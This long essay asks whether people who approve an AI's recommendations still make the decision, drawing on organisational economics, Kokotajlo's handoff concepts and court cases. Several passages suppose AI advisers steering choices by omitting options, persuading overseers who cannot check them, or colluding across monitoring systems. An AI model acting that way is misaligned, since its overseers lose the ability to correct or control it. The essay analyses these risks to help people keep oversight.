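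By then the director might be unable to manage without the AI. Buijsman and colleagues cite a study in which financial professionals reported that as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers and about how to do their tasks unaided. In another study, students who had used an AI assistant to help them comment on each other's work wrote shorter and more generic comments after they lost it. If nobody at the hospital can choose a protocol without the AI, the director's right to reject its advice is of little use.

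Other people can also make it hard to stop deferring. Doctors who prescribe more opioids than NarxCare advises risk losing their licences. When a doctor facing that risk agrees with the system, one can hardly infer that she still judges it worth following.

Buijsman and colleagues recommend giving people their own work instead of having them correct a machine. They describe a breast-screening study in which a radiologist and an AI system examined the images independently, and the clinic sent a patient for more tests if either suspected cancer. This found more cancers than the usual two radiologists did, and it let the radiologist keep practising. The director could ask a few of her doctors to recommend a protocol before they see the AI's recommendation. Their recommendations might be worse than the AI's, but the hospital would still have people who could recommend a protocol themselves.

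A change in the standards she uses to judge the AI is harder to guard against. Jakesch and colleagues had people write about whether social media is good for society, with help from a language model biased one way or the other. Their posts tended to reflect the model's bias, and so did the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10% of participants noticed the bias when it agreed with their own opinion, and 30% when it did not. Buijsman and colleagues argue that a change in someone's values is authentic only if she can become aware of it, since otherwise she cannot judge whether it fits who she is.

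A director who regards a death as five times as bad as a case of lasting kidney damage might, after two years of the AI's recommendations, regard it as only twice as bad. She could then review the system conscientiously and approve of it because it had changed her mind. Before she starts using the system, it would help her to write down her weights and what would make her stop, then compare them with her views a year later. If her views had changed, she could ask whether anything she had learned about kidney damage justified the change.

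## Formal authority and real authority

Whether the director decides on B depends partly on what she has judged for herself. Who controls which protocol her patients get is a separate question, which an outsider could investigate without knowing what she was thinking. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over it. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's board but usually little control over it. The board may do what the top executives want, and the executives often approve whatever the company's divisions propose.

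Aghion and Tirole explain this by looking at who knows what. A boss can always overrule her subordinate, but she has little reason to if he knows far more than she does and wants roughly the same things.

### Approving a proposal one cannot judge

In their model, a principal has the right to choose between several projects, and an agent investigates them and proposes one. Knowledge is all or nothing, so each of them either knows how every project would turn out or cannot tell the projects apart. Four quantities matter:

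- *E*, the probability that the principal is informed
- *e*, the probability that the agent is informed
- *V*, the value to the principal of the project that is best for her
- α, the congruence of their interests, meaning the fraction of *V* that she can expect from the agent's favourite project

An informed principal picks her own favourite. If only the agent is informed, she approves his proposal. If neither is informed, nothing happens, because some of the projects would do serious harm and nobody wants to choose blindly. Leaving aside what it costs her to become informed, the principal's expected payoff is

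*EV* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*V*.

Suppose the director has to rule on 1,000 possible changes to treatment. She is informed about 10% of them and the AI about 90%, independently of each other. She decides 100 cases herself. In 810 cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 1,000), only the AI is informed, and she accepts its proposal. In the other 90, neither is informed, and treatment stays the same. The director has the right to decide all 1,000 cases, but the AI has real authority over 81% of them.

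She may still be right to approve its proposals. Suppose the AI's preferred treatment is also hers 80% of the time and is no better than the current one the rest of the time, so α is 0.8. If *V* is 100, she can expect 0.1 × 100 + 0.81 × 80, or 74.8, per decision. If she refused to approve anything she did not understand, she could expect only 10.

The drawback is that in 162 of the 810 cases, she approves something she would have rejected if she had been informed. She overrules the AI in only 18 cases, one-ninth as many, because both of them are informed in 90 cases and they disagree in a fifth of these.

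The calculation assumes that the AI's bad proposals do no harm. If each one did *L* of harm to the hospital, she should approve proposals she does not understand only if α*V* is greater than (1 − α)*L*. With an *L* of 200, approving gains the hospital 40 on average if α is 0.8 but loses it 50 if α is 0.5, so she needs some idea of α. Herrmann and colleagues, who studied delegation to agents with different values, object that models like this one assume the principal knows the agent's bias, which is unrealistic for AI.

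An uninformed principal can sometimes still use her authority. Aghion and Tirole call information hard if the other party can verify it without effort, and soft if the other party can only treat it as a suggestion. In one case they mention, a project the agent might propose would harm the principal. If his information is hard, she can refuse to approve his proposal until he shows her that it is not the harmful one. The AI's analysis is soft information for the director, but some facts about B may be hard. She could refuse to sign until the AI showed her that B uses no drug the regulator has withdrawn, even though she could not judge whether B was the best protocol.

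### How control moves to the adviser

Real authority can move to an adviser even if nobody changes the rules. In the model, becoming informed helps the principal only when the agent would have known nothing or wanted something else, so it is worth (1 − α*e*)*V* to her. With the numbers above, that is 28. If the AI improves until it is always informed and shares her preference 95% of the time, the value falls to 5. The director then gains less than a fifth as much from studying the proposals, and if she studies them less, the AI will settle more of them.

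Overload has the same effect. If the director receives forty recommendations a week, needs four hours to understand each one, and has eight hours to spare, he can understand at most two of them. Aghion and Tirole find that a firm can benefit from some overload, because subordinates work harder to find good projects when their boss is too busy to overrule them. An AI probably does not need this encouragement, so a hospital has less to gain by overloading its director.

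Urgency also matters. Suppose the director can delay her decision while she studies the options, and each week of study gives her a 10% chance of identifying the best protocol. With an α of 0.8, each week of delay loses 80% of what the best protocol would have gained in that week. In return, she has a 10% chance of gaining the missing 20% in every week that remains. The delay is worthwhile only if 0.1 × 0.2 × *T* > 0.8, where *T* is the number of weeks before something better replaces the protocol, so she should approve the AI's proposal at once unless she expects the protocol to last more than 40 weeks.

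### Trust handoff and decision handoff

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about the future of AI, described a similar separation in *Types of Handoff to AIs* in March 2026. In a decision handoff, AI systems make the decisions in practice, even if humans still approve them. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the AI has real authority, whoever has formal authority. In a trust handoff, AI systems could do serious harm if they chose to, so people rely on them not to.

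Kokotajlo is mainly concerned with AI systems that could take over the world or steer a whole society, but he also gives small examples, such as a programmer who lets an AI write most of his code. The programmer has handed off trust if the AI could have hidden security flaws in the code without his noticing. He has handed off decisions if he gives the AI only a general goal and accepts every suggestion that does not look insane within two seconds.

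A hospital could hand off trust to an AI without handing off decisions, or the reverse. If doctors set every dose but an AI controls the pumps that deliver the drugs, the hospital has handed off a great deal of trust but few decisions. If the director always signs for whichever of protocols A and B the AI recommends, she has handed off that decision, but the most harm the AI can do is recommend the worse one. Kokotajlo finds it hard to imagine a whole society handing off decisions without trust, because AI systems that made all the important decisions could probably also take over.

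To explain decision handoff, he describes a child king who trusts his Grand Vizier to run the kingdom. The king's word is still law, but an outsider trying to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour, ban a new religion or reform its taxes should study the vizier's mind, not the king's. Similarly, people have handed off a decision to an AI if an outsider trying to predict the decision should study what the AI thinks and wants, and mostly ignore what the humans do.

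Kokotajlo takes another example from the fictional scenario *AI 2027*. In one of its endings, superintelligent AI systems obey a human Oversight Committee. The systems negotiate a complex treaty with their Chinese counterpart, and the committee does not object. Whenever it had objected before, the systems had patiently explained why it was wrong, and the committee had come to agree.

He expects powerful people to hand off trust too early and decisions too late, though he is not confident of this. For a time, AI systems could then do enormous harm, while requiring human approval would mostly slow down their useful work. He gives a good reason for handing off trust and decisions at different times. A board might be sure that a candidate for chief executive would never lie to it or resist being fired, and still not appoint her because her values differ from its own.

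In a reply to the post, another writer argues that fully handing decisions to an AI will probably go well only if the AI is competent at tasks that are extremely hard to check and is really trying to do what people want on them. People would also find it hardest to establish the AI's record on these tasks.

### Objections to the terms

One commenter complains that both terms are vague. Kokotajlo says that ideally people might never hand off trust, because AI systems would monitor each other. But he also describes a system of AI models that all monitor each other as an extreme form of trust handoff, since they could still collude. The commenter asks whether such monitoring avoids trust handoff or is an example of it. Without a clear definition, nobody can show that a prediction of trust handoff by a certain date was wrong. Kokotajlo accepts that the concepts would be better if they were easier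 to measure.

The same commenter argues that human institutions would count as trust handoffs too. A company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, and its board spends relatively little time overseeing them. Workers as a class could expropriate shareholders, yet it seems odd to say that shareholders have handed off trust to them, because people have strong incentives not to do these things.

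The definition does seem too broad if it covers every group that could do harm by acting together, however unlikely they are to do so. Suppose three nurses would have to cooperate to poison a ward unnoticed, and one nurse in a thousand would be willing. If their characters are independent, the chance that all three are willing is one in a billion. If three copies of one AI model did the same jobs, and the model had the same one-in-a-thousand chance of being willing, the chance that all three are willing could still be one in a thousand. The commenter suggests asking how much oversight there is, how good the checks and balances are, and how much power is concentrated in a single AI. These questions are easier to answer, and we can see from the answers why a hospital staffed by many different people differs from one that runs on copies of one system.

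Another commenter asks about a president who makes all his own decisions but bases them on an AI's briefings and analyses. The commenter suggests calling this an "epistemic handoff", since it might in effect be a decision handoff. Whether the president has handed off his decisions depends on what he could find out without the AI. A president who also hears from ambassadors, newspapers and rival agencies can notice that a briefing left something out. If everything he knows comes from one AI, it can often control his decision by choosing what to tell him.

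LessWrong's *Handoff* (2026) lists several dimensions of handoff, including how closely people still scrutinise the AI's decisions, which decisions it makes and how easily people could reverse the arrangement. This is better than a yes-or-no definition, but people still need a way to tell who controls a particular decision. There are at least six tests for this, and each gives the wrong answer in some cases.

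### Can the human say no?

The veto test is the easiest to apply, because the rules usually specify who can reject a proposal. But the child king has full control of his kingdom according to this test. He can forbid an invasion, but everything he knows about the neighbouring country comes from the vizier, so he has no grounds for forbidding it. A veto gives its holder very little control if he has no grounds for using it. If the director rejected one recommendation in ten at random, she would often use her veto but still have no control over whether her patients got the better protocol.

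Counting a boss's vetoes does not show how much real authority she has. Aghion and Tirole warn that an agent who knows his boss will reject a project may not propose it. A king who would never agree to a war might therefore have great influence over his vizier without vetoing anything. Aghion and Tirole also distinguish rubber-stamping from forbearance, in which a boss understands the proposal and would have preferred another, but lets it pass because the matter is minor. An informed boss who does this can veto almost as rarely as an ignorant one who signs everything.

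### Whose mind predicts the outcome?

Kokotajlo's prediction test gives the right answer about the king but the wrong one in more ordinary cases. Suppose a woman carries an umbrella exactly when the weather forecaster predicts rain, which he does on 30% of days. Someone who knows the forecasts can predict her choice every day. Someone who knows only that she hates getting wet and trusts the forecaster does best by always guessing "no umbrella", which is right 70% of the time. By the prediction test, the forecaster decides whether she carries an umbrella, even though he may not know she exists.

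The test fails here because it detects only what varies. The woman hates getting wet every day, so her dislike of rain doesn't help anyone predict which days she will carry an umbrella, but without it she would leave the umbrella at home whatever the forecaster said. The vizier, by contrast, could probably still talk the king into an invasion even if the king lost his taste for war.

Aghion and Tirole suggest that we can also identify who has real authority by looking at whom people court. If drug companies stopped inviting the director to lunch and started rewriting their websites to influence AI models' recommendations, they would presumably have concluded that the AI now chose the drugs. This evidence is useful because the companies have money at stake, but it has the same weakness as the prediction test, since an umbrella manufacturer trying to sell the woman more umbrellas would also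 do better to bribe the forecaster than the woman.

### Whose replacement would change the outcome?

One can also imagine replacing the human while keeping the adviser, and then the reverse. A group of hospitals could try this with invented cases. Suppose the AI recommends B to half of the hospitals' directors and A to the other half. If 97% of the first half and 6% of the second half choose B, changing the recommendation changes the choice in 91 cases out of 100. Two directors picked at random from the same half would disagree, on average, only about 9 times in 100. In this group, the AI's recommendation affects the choice far more than who the director is.

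Directors who have no AI also disagree with each other, which complicates the comparison. The blogger benjosaur makes this point in *Does the human still make the decision?* about officials who analyse the public's views on a proposed policy. Different officials would reach different conclusions even without AI, so a different conclusion with AI does not show that people have lost control. One has to compare the range of conclusions people reach with AI to the range they reach without it.

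The result also depends on who the replacement is. If another person who hates getting wet took the umbrella carrier's place, nothing would change, and the test would suggest that she had no control. The test needs a replacement who wants something different, such as a person who enjoys the rain. For the director, a suitable replacement would be someone who thought kidney damage almost as bad as death. If the hospital would still adopt B with that person in charge, the current director has no real authority over how to weigh the two harms.

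Even a well-chosen replacement can mislead when two people would have made the same choice independently. If the director and her deputy both studied the protocols and both preferred B, replacing either one would not change the outcome, but it would be wrong to conclude that neither of them controlled it.

### Who frames the question and the options?

In government, benjosaur has to ensure that decisions are "not delegated" to AI. The usual way to satisfy this rule is to have a human make the final decision, but earlier steps determine what that decision is about. For example, when thousands of people respond to a public consultation, an AI can sort their answers by theme. Someone has to judge which themes matter most, and any summary loses information. A minister who reads only the summary may never consider a policy that another summary would have suggested.

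An adviser that chooses which options to present can get its way even with a human who understands everything put before her. Suppose there are five protocols, and B would be the director's third choice if she knew about all of them. An AI that wants B can offer her only B and her fourth choice, leaving out the two she would like better. She will then choose B for good reasons. Aghion and Tirole's model allows for something similar, since the agent chooses which projects to report.

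The framing test can also wrongly indicate a loss of control, because somebody frames almost every choice. A restaurant's menu limits what its customers can order, but they still choose their own dinner. In one of benjosaur's examples, a man programs his calendar to add "You should message her" to a reminder of a friend's birthday. He wrote the instruction himself, even though it feels as if the calendar has taken over. It matters more whether the person can find out what the adviser left out and ask for it. The director could ask the AI to list every protocol it considered and explain why it rejected each one. She might not be able to judge the reasons, but she could show the list to a specialist, who might notice a missing protocol.

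### Would anyone notice a bad adviser?

If her forecaster were useless, the umbrella carrier would soon find out. He predicts rain about nine times a month, and if his forecasts were worthless, it would rain on only about three of those days. He would have less than a 1 in 200 chance of being right seven or more times out of nine by luck. If the child king's vizier were incompetent, the king might never find out, because he hears about the kingdom's affairs only from the vizier. This difference largely explains why the woman controls what she carries while the king does not control his kingdom.

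It also shows why the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* is troubling. Each time, the members agreed that their objections had been mistaken. They would have had the same experience with a wise AI as with a bad but very persuasive one, so their agreement is not evidence that they would have noticed the difference.

A hospital can measure how well its staff notice bad advice. It could secretly insert 20 flawed recommendations among 400 real ones from an AI. If the staff approved a flawed one, the hospital would withdraw it before it affected a patient. If they caught only 3 of the 20, the hospital would know that staff miss about 85% of such mistakes. The inserted flaws would have to resemble the AI's real mistakes, which is hard to ensure when nobody can assess its analysis.

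The noticing test does not distinguish between noticing a problem and being able to act on it. Passengers may realise at once that their pilot is incompetent, but they can do little about it. The person who notices may also be someone other than the director. If a regulator would catch a bad adviser, her patients are safer, but she has no more control than before. The test also cannot detect an adviser that does excellent work toward aims somewhat different from hers, because nothing it does will look like a mistake.

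### Can the human withdraw at bearable cost?

Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement they call contingent delegation, in which the agent goes ahead without approval and the principal can stop him later at some cost. She will stop him only if his choice is bad enough to justify that cost. If taking the hospital off B would cost the director the equivalent of 30 units in training and supplies, she will accept any choice by the AI that leaves her less than 30 units worse off. If the cost rises to 80, she will accept much worse choices, so the AI gains real authority although it has no new powers.

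Nardo (2026), in *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, discusses withdrawal on a larger scale. AI systems in charge of important decisions might hand them back, for instance after concluding that people should not have delegated them. Nardo therefore thinks people should not dismantle their own decision-making institutions in the meantime. But people can really withdraw only if they can take decisions back without the AI's agreement.

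A reply to Nardo argues that keeping institutions is not enough if the people in them lose their skills. People tend to hand over the most demanding decisions first, and those decisions taught them the most. Reviewing a proposal takes less skill than producing one, so their reviews may sound competent long after they have lost the ability to do without the AI. If the AI performs well, nothing will expose the loss. This is a plausible account of how the cost of withdrawal could rise from 30 to 80 without appearing in any budget. If some doctors still recommended protocols before seeing the AI's choice, the hospital could estimate that cost from how long they took and how good their recommendations were.

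The withdrawal test is too generous to people who could stop deferring but never think about it, such as the director who approves everything unread. The alternative to deferring also matters. A king who can dismiss his vizier only by appointing another can change who runs the kingdom but cannot run it himself.

### Applying the tests to the director

The tests give different results for the umbrella carrier, the king and the director. In this comparison, the director drew up the shortlist of protocols herself and adopts whichever one the AI expects to cause fewer deaths.

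| | **Umbrella carrier** | **Child king** | **Director** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Can the human say no?** | Yes | Yes, but he has no grounds to | Yes, but she seldom has grounds to |
| **Whose mind predicts the outcome?** | The forecaster's | The vizier's | The AI's |
| **Whose replacement would change it?** | Either one's | Only the vizier's | The AI's, or hers if the new director had other aims |
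| **Who frames the choice?** | She does | The vizier | She does |
| **Would anyone notice a bad adviser?** | Yes, within a month or so | Probably not | Only if it was very bad |
| **Can the human withdraw?** | Yes, at once | Only by finding another vizier | Yes, but at a cost that may rise |

The director resembles the umbrella carrier because she chose the aim and the options, and a director with other aims would have used the AI differently. The AI has real authority over which of the two protocols the hospital adopts, but she keeps it over whether to consult the AI and what to ask. If the AI had also drawn up the shortlist and chosen how to weigh deaths against kidney damage, she would be much more like the king, even though she would still sign the order.

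She is weakest at noticing when the AI is wrong. If B killed 20% of patients when the AI had forecast 8%, she would see about 40 deaths among her first 200 patients instead of 16, and would certainly investigate. But she could easily miss a difference of two percentage points for years.

The director could leave some patients on A. Suppose the hospital treats 1,000 patients a year and assigns 200 of them to A at random. Staff would remember how to use A, so she could stop using B more easily. But if the AI is right 90% of the time and the better protocol saves 2 lives per 100 patients, she should expect about three extra deaths a year. She would also need more than ten years to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If twenty hospitals did the same and pooled their results, they could have an answer in about six months. She can therefore gain more control over the AI by pooling results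 with other hospitals than by watching it more closely herself.

### Promises of human involvement

Governments have promised to keep humans involved in some military decisions without saying which of these tests they mean. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said in November that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI. An officer who approved every strike an AI proposed, without any grounds for judging them, would be involved in this sense. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

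In an earlier and more specific promise, Xi and Joe Biden agreed in 2024 that humans would always make the final decision on using nuclear weapons, according to the American think tank CNAS (2026). The promise rules out a launch that no human has approved, but a president could keep it and still choose from options an AI had drawn up, relying on a warning that only the AI could assess.

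## What courts require of decision-makers who rely on advice

The law often gives a power to a particular person, such as a minister, a trustee or a company director, who then has to rely on advisers to use it. If someone harmed by the result goes to court, the judges may have to decide whether the minister, trustee or director used the power or let somebody else use it. Courts in several countries have ruled on this question, and they do not all agree.

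### Acting under dictation

In English law, a public official with discretion must not let someone else dictate how she uses it. The standard example is *H Lavender & Son v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970). A company wanted to dig gravel on good farmland and appealed to the Minister of Housing for planning permission. He refused because the Minister of Agriculture objected, and his policy was not to release such land if that minister objected. The judge quashed the refusal because Parliament had given the decision to the Minister of Housing, and his policy let the Minister of Agriculture make it.

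The minister could lawfully have consulted his colleague and given the objection great weight, but he was wrong to commit himself to accepting it whatever the company said. In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1971), the House of Lords allowed public authorities to have rules they almost always follow, provided they are willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

The rule against dictation applies no matter how good the adviser is. If the Minister of Agriculture had been right about farmland 99% of the time, the refusal would still have been unlawful. If a statute gave the hospital director the power to choose protocols, she could not lawfully announce that she would adopt whatever the AI recommended. She could follow every recommendation if she considered in each case whether there was a reason not to, though an outsider might see no difference between the two policies for years.

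### Must the official read the evidence?

American courts once seemed to require more. In the 1930s, the Secretary of Agriculture set maximum rates for livestock agents at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents alleged that he had neither heard nor read the evidence and arguments, and knew about the case only from talking to his staff. A lower court struck out these allegations, but the U.S. Supreme Court restored them in *Morgan v. United States* (1936). It held that whoever decides such a case must personally consider the evidence, though assistants may collect and analyse it.

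When the case went back, the Secretary testified that he had dipped into the bulky record to get its drift and had read the agents' written arguments at home. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1938) struck down his order on another ground, that the agents had never had a fair chance to answer the government's case against them. The justices added that courts should not probe an official's mental processes if he has given the hearing the law requires. In 1941, when the dispute reached them again, they said that nobody should have questioned the Secretary about his thinking, just as nobody questions judges about theirs. Since *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), people challenging a decision that comes with formal findings have needed strong evidence of bad faith or improper behaviour before they can question the official who made it.

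American officials therefore have a duty to consider the evidence, but courts will rarely find out whether they did. Courts have good reason to limit such inquiries, since officials could spend much of their time in court if every disappointed applicant could cross-examine them. But this means an official who signs good reasons written by her staff will usually be safe, whether or not she has read them.

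Software might change this by recording whether decision-makers open the advice they approve. The director at the other hospital approves forty AI recommendations a week without opening them, and a log would probably show this. A court that accepted the log as evidence would not need to question him about his thinking.

### Trustees who sign what they are given

Trustees manage property for other people's benefit, and English courts have looked more closely at their thinking. In *Turner v Turner* (1983), trustees had for years signed every document their solicitors put in front of them, including three deeds giving away trust property. They had not read or understood the deeds and did not know they had any choice. The judge held that trustees have a duty to consider whether to give away trust property before they do it. Because these trustees had never considered it, he treated the deeds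 as void.

This is close to the philosophical argument that people who merely sign do not decide, but the standard is low. The trustees failed to meet it because they had not thought about whether to make the gifts, not because they could not assess their solicitors' advice.

The UK Supreme Court's *Futter and another v The Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs* (2013) deals with trustees who considered their decision but relied on bad advice. Mark Futter and a solicitor, Cutbill, were the trustees of two family trusts. Cutbill's firm advised that if the trustees paid out money from the trusts, losses would cancel the taxable gains. They paid all the capital of one trust to Futter and £36,000 from the other to his children. The firm had overlooked a subsection of the tax legislation, so Futter faced a large tax bill. The trustees asked the court to undo the payments because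 they had not considered the true tax position.

The court refused. Lord Walker held that a decision within the trustees' powers can be undone on this ground only if they breached their duty. Trustees who conscientiously obtain and follow apparently competent professional advice do not breach it, even if the advice is wrong. Their duty "does not extend to being right" on every occasion. The beneficiaries may be able to sue the adviser, though Lord Walker thought such a claim would rarely be strong enough to ensure they recovered all their losses.

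He also repeated his earlier statement that it is "for advisers to advise and for trustees to decide", and that trustees may not delegate their discretions, even to experts, unless they have authority to do so. The facts of the case suggest why trustees can still follow advice they cannot check. The tax advice to Futter and Cutbill covered what would happen if they made the payments, but not who should benefit from the trusts. If the solicitors had picked the recipients and the amounts, and the trustees had accepted those choices without considering them, they would have been much closer to the trustees in *Turner*. By the same reasoning, the director has a stronger position when she relies on the AI's forecast of deaths than when she signs because it recommended adopting B.

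Trustees who do something they had no power to do may be liable even if they followed good advice from excellent solicitors, although a court can excuse them. Similarly, if B used a drug that the regulator had withdrawn, the AI's recommendation would be very unlikely to make the director's order lawful.

Trustees may also have less room to rely on others when they have to settle a question of fact. Lord Walker discusses a 1986 case in which a Mr Kerr, who had angina, claimed a pension on the ground that he could never work again. The scheme's insurer took its own medical advice and said it would reject the claim, and the trustee company followed the insurer. The Court of Appeal held that the rejection had no effect because the company's board had not given the claim properly informed consideration, and it told the company to consider the claim again. The court did not blame the board, because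 information had failed to reach it.

Lord Walker explains that the trustee in Kerr's case had no real discretion. It had to judge whether Kerr was permanently disabled, and courts intervene more readily when a trustee has misunderstood the facts on such a question. If Kerr was permanently disabled, he was entitled to the pension, and he should not lose it because information did not reach the trustee. Futter's family had no comparable right to a decision that took the correct tax rules into account. An epistemologist might expect courts to intervene less readily on questions of fact, because it is usually easier to justify deferring to an expert about a fact than about what to do.

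### Directors and their experts

A statute in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees. It also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from anyone else, if the company chose that person with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the subject is within that person's expertise.

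The best-known case of directors relying on someone too readily is *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, decided by the Delaware Supreme Court in 1985. Jerome Van Gorkom, who ran Trans Union, called a board meeting and announced for the first time that he had found a buyer for the company. He spoke for about twenty minutes, and nobody had given the board a study of what the company was worth. The directors approved the sale after two hours. According to *Due Care as a Prerequisite for Protection Under the Business Judgment Rule*, they relied solely on his account of the deal. The court held them personally liable for gross negligence. It ruled that the statute protecting directors who rely on reports did not apply, because Van Gorkom knew too little about the agreement for his talk to count as such a report.

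The directors needed to ask where the price of $55 a share had come from, though they did not need to value the company themselves. If they had asked, they would have learned that Van Gorkom had suggested it. A person with no training in finance could have asked that question and understood the answer.

*Brehm v. Eisner* (2000) shows how much the statute protects directors who do use an expert. Disney's board had approved an employment contract for the company's president, Michael Ovitz, who left after little more than a year with a payoff that the shareholders valued at about $140 million. The shareholders complained that the board had never calculated what dismissing him would cost. The board had consulted an expert on executive pay, but he had not calculated it either. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the complaint did not overcome the directors' protection for relying on the expert.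 It said shareholders could overcome that protection by showing, for example, that the directors did not really rely on the expert, that they had no reasonable grounds to think the subject was within his competence, or that the missing point was so obvious that ignoring it was grossly negligent regardless of his advice.

Shareholders seldom win damages from directors for lack of care. Open Casebook's *Smith v. Van Gorkom* describes the case as the only one in which Delaware courts made directors with no personal stake pay such damages. Delaware's legislature responded by letting companies remove this liability in their charters, and most now do. According to the casebook, a court would probably not hold the directors liable on the same facts today.

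The statute may not cover advice from an AI, since it lists officers, employees, committees and "any other person". A hospital company's board would be safer if it hired a statistician to test the AI's record and relied on her report. She would be an expert on how often the AI is right, and the directors could choose her with care even though they could not assess the AI's analysis of B.

### When the adviser's output is itself the decision

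In all of these cases, the courts asked whether the person with the power to decide did enough. Under European data protection law, they can also ask whether the adviser has already decided. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

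SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores for how likely people are to repay a loan. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score. It told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. A bank officer who turned her down might have said, like the hospital director, that the computer only advised him.

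In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected SCHUFA's argument. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, so that it plays a determining role in whether the person gets credit. The court gave two main reasons. First, the word "decision" in Article 22 is broad enough to include a score, and the German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan to a consumer whose score was too low. Second, if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score, and the bank would not know how to explain it.

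As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the first reason depends on a finding of fact about how banks behave. That finding is weaker evidence than it seems that the score controls the decision. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores. If its loan officers would have refused 95 of them anyway after reading their files, the score has changed very few outcomes, but if they would have refused only 40, it has changed most of them. The judges did not need to establish which was true, because their second reason applies in both cases. An applicant needs to know how SCHUFA arrived at her score whenever the bank relies heavily on it, regardless of who is thought to have made the decision.

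The ruling makes such scoring unlawful unless an exception in Article 22 applies because a contract requires the scoring, a law authorises it or the person affected explicitly consents to it. Even then, that person must have safeguards, including at least the right to have a human intervene and to contest the result.

In February 2025, the same court ruled that an Austrian woman was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how an automated credit check had used her data. A mobile phone company had refused her a contract costing about €10 a month because of the check. The court held that a complicated formula would not be enough, but that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The director who opens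 nothing would have trouble showing such involvement, although he approves every recommendation himself.

### A letter that nobody had decided to send

An Australian court reached almost the opposite result about a computer's output. In 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about $1,157,000, including roughly $335,000 in interest, which he asked the office to cancel. The officer handling his request typed details into a computer template, which produced a letter stating that the office would accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, including interest. The officer did not read the letter before it went out. Relying on it, Pintarich borrowed money from a bank and paid the full sum on time. The tax office then said that it had not yet decided about the interest, and later refused to cancel most of it.

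In the Federal Court of Australia case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges thought the natural reading of the letter was that the lump sum would settle the whole debt. But two of them held that the tax office had not decided to cancel the interest. Such a decision, they said, requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and express it outwardly. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to cancel so much. The majority accepted that this might seem unfair to Pintarich, but thought the situation was unlikely to arise very often.

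Justice Kerr dissented. The officer had the authority to decide, the letter looked like a decision, and nothing had warned Pintarich that it was not one. Kerr thought it would undermine basic principles of administrative law if an official could disown such a letter by saying he had meant something else. He also argued that the law's idea of a decision "cannot be static", because government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk, without any human mental process. For the same reason, he doubted such cases would stay rare.

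The majority's test does not cover every kind of decision. The majority discussed an earlier case in which two organisations each applied to hold a polo tournament on the same beach on the same day. The council gave one a permit, and the court held that in doing so the council had decided to refuse the other, even if nobody had thought about refusing it. The majority accepted this result because the facts were unusual and the question was whether the losing organisation could have the refusal reviewed.

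Kerr has the better argument about Pintarich's letter. Under the majority's test, the tax office benefited from its officer's failure to read what he sent, since the letter would probably have bound the office if he had read it and meant it. The test also depended heavily on the officer's own account of his thoughts, evidence of a kind that American courts try not to hear. But under a test based only on appearances, a template error could cancel a debt that no official had considered cancelling. The Tax Institute (2018) reports that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal because it had insufficient prospects of success.

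### Why the answers differ

The trustees in *Turner* signed documents without reading them, and the judge held that they had not used their power. But in *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), an English court held a woman who ran a café to the small print in an order for a cigarette machine, even though she had signed without reading it. The results differ because trustees must use their powers for the beneficiaries, who need protection from careless signatures, while a seller needs to rely on a customer's signature.

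Neither the court in SCHUFA nor the court in Pintarich was trying to say what deciding is in general. The woman's SCHUFA score counted as a decision, even if nobody there had thought about it, because Article 22 exists to protect people from automated judgements. In the case of Pintarich's letter, the Australian judges were asking whether an official had used a power that Parliament had given him.

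So a court ruling cannot settle whether the director really decided on B. A judge might hold her responsible because her patients need somebody to answer for the order, even if she understood nothing about it. The cases are still useful evidence on that question, because judges have had to draw lines in real disputes with a lot at stake. Lord Walker and the Delaware judges both let people follow expert advice that turns out to be wrong, provided they considered the decision themselves and had good reason to think the adviser competent. This fits the view that someone can decide by judging her adviser. It would be hard to run a pension fund or a company if the law required more.

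### The director in court

The rules that would apply to the director depend on what sort of hospital she runs and what her patients complain about. Suppose she has checked the AI's record on past clinical trials, asked what data it used, considered whether her own patients are unusual, and then adopted B. She has done much more than the trustees in *Turner*, and she has not bound herself in advance as the Minister of Housing did. If B turned out to be worse, a court that applied the reasoning in *Futter* would probably not find a breach of duty. The main doubt is whether it would treat an AI as an apparently competent professional adviser. Solicitors have qualifications, and clients can sue them for negligence. If the hospital's contract prevented it from suing the AI's maker, a court might expect her to have examined the system more closely before relying on it.

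The director who opens nothing would do badly under most of these rules. Unlike the trustees in *Turner*, he knows he can say no, but he has not applied his mind to any of the forty recommendations. He also has no grounds for thinking the system competent, so he could not easily claim the protection Delaware gives directors who rely on experts.

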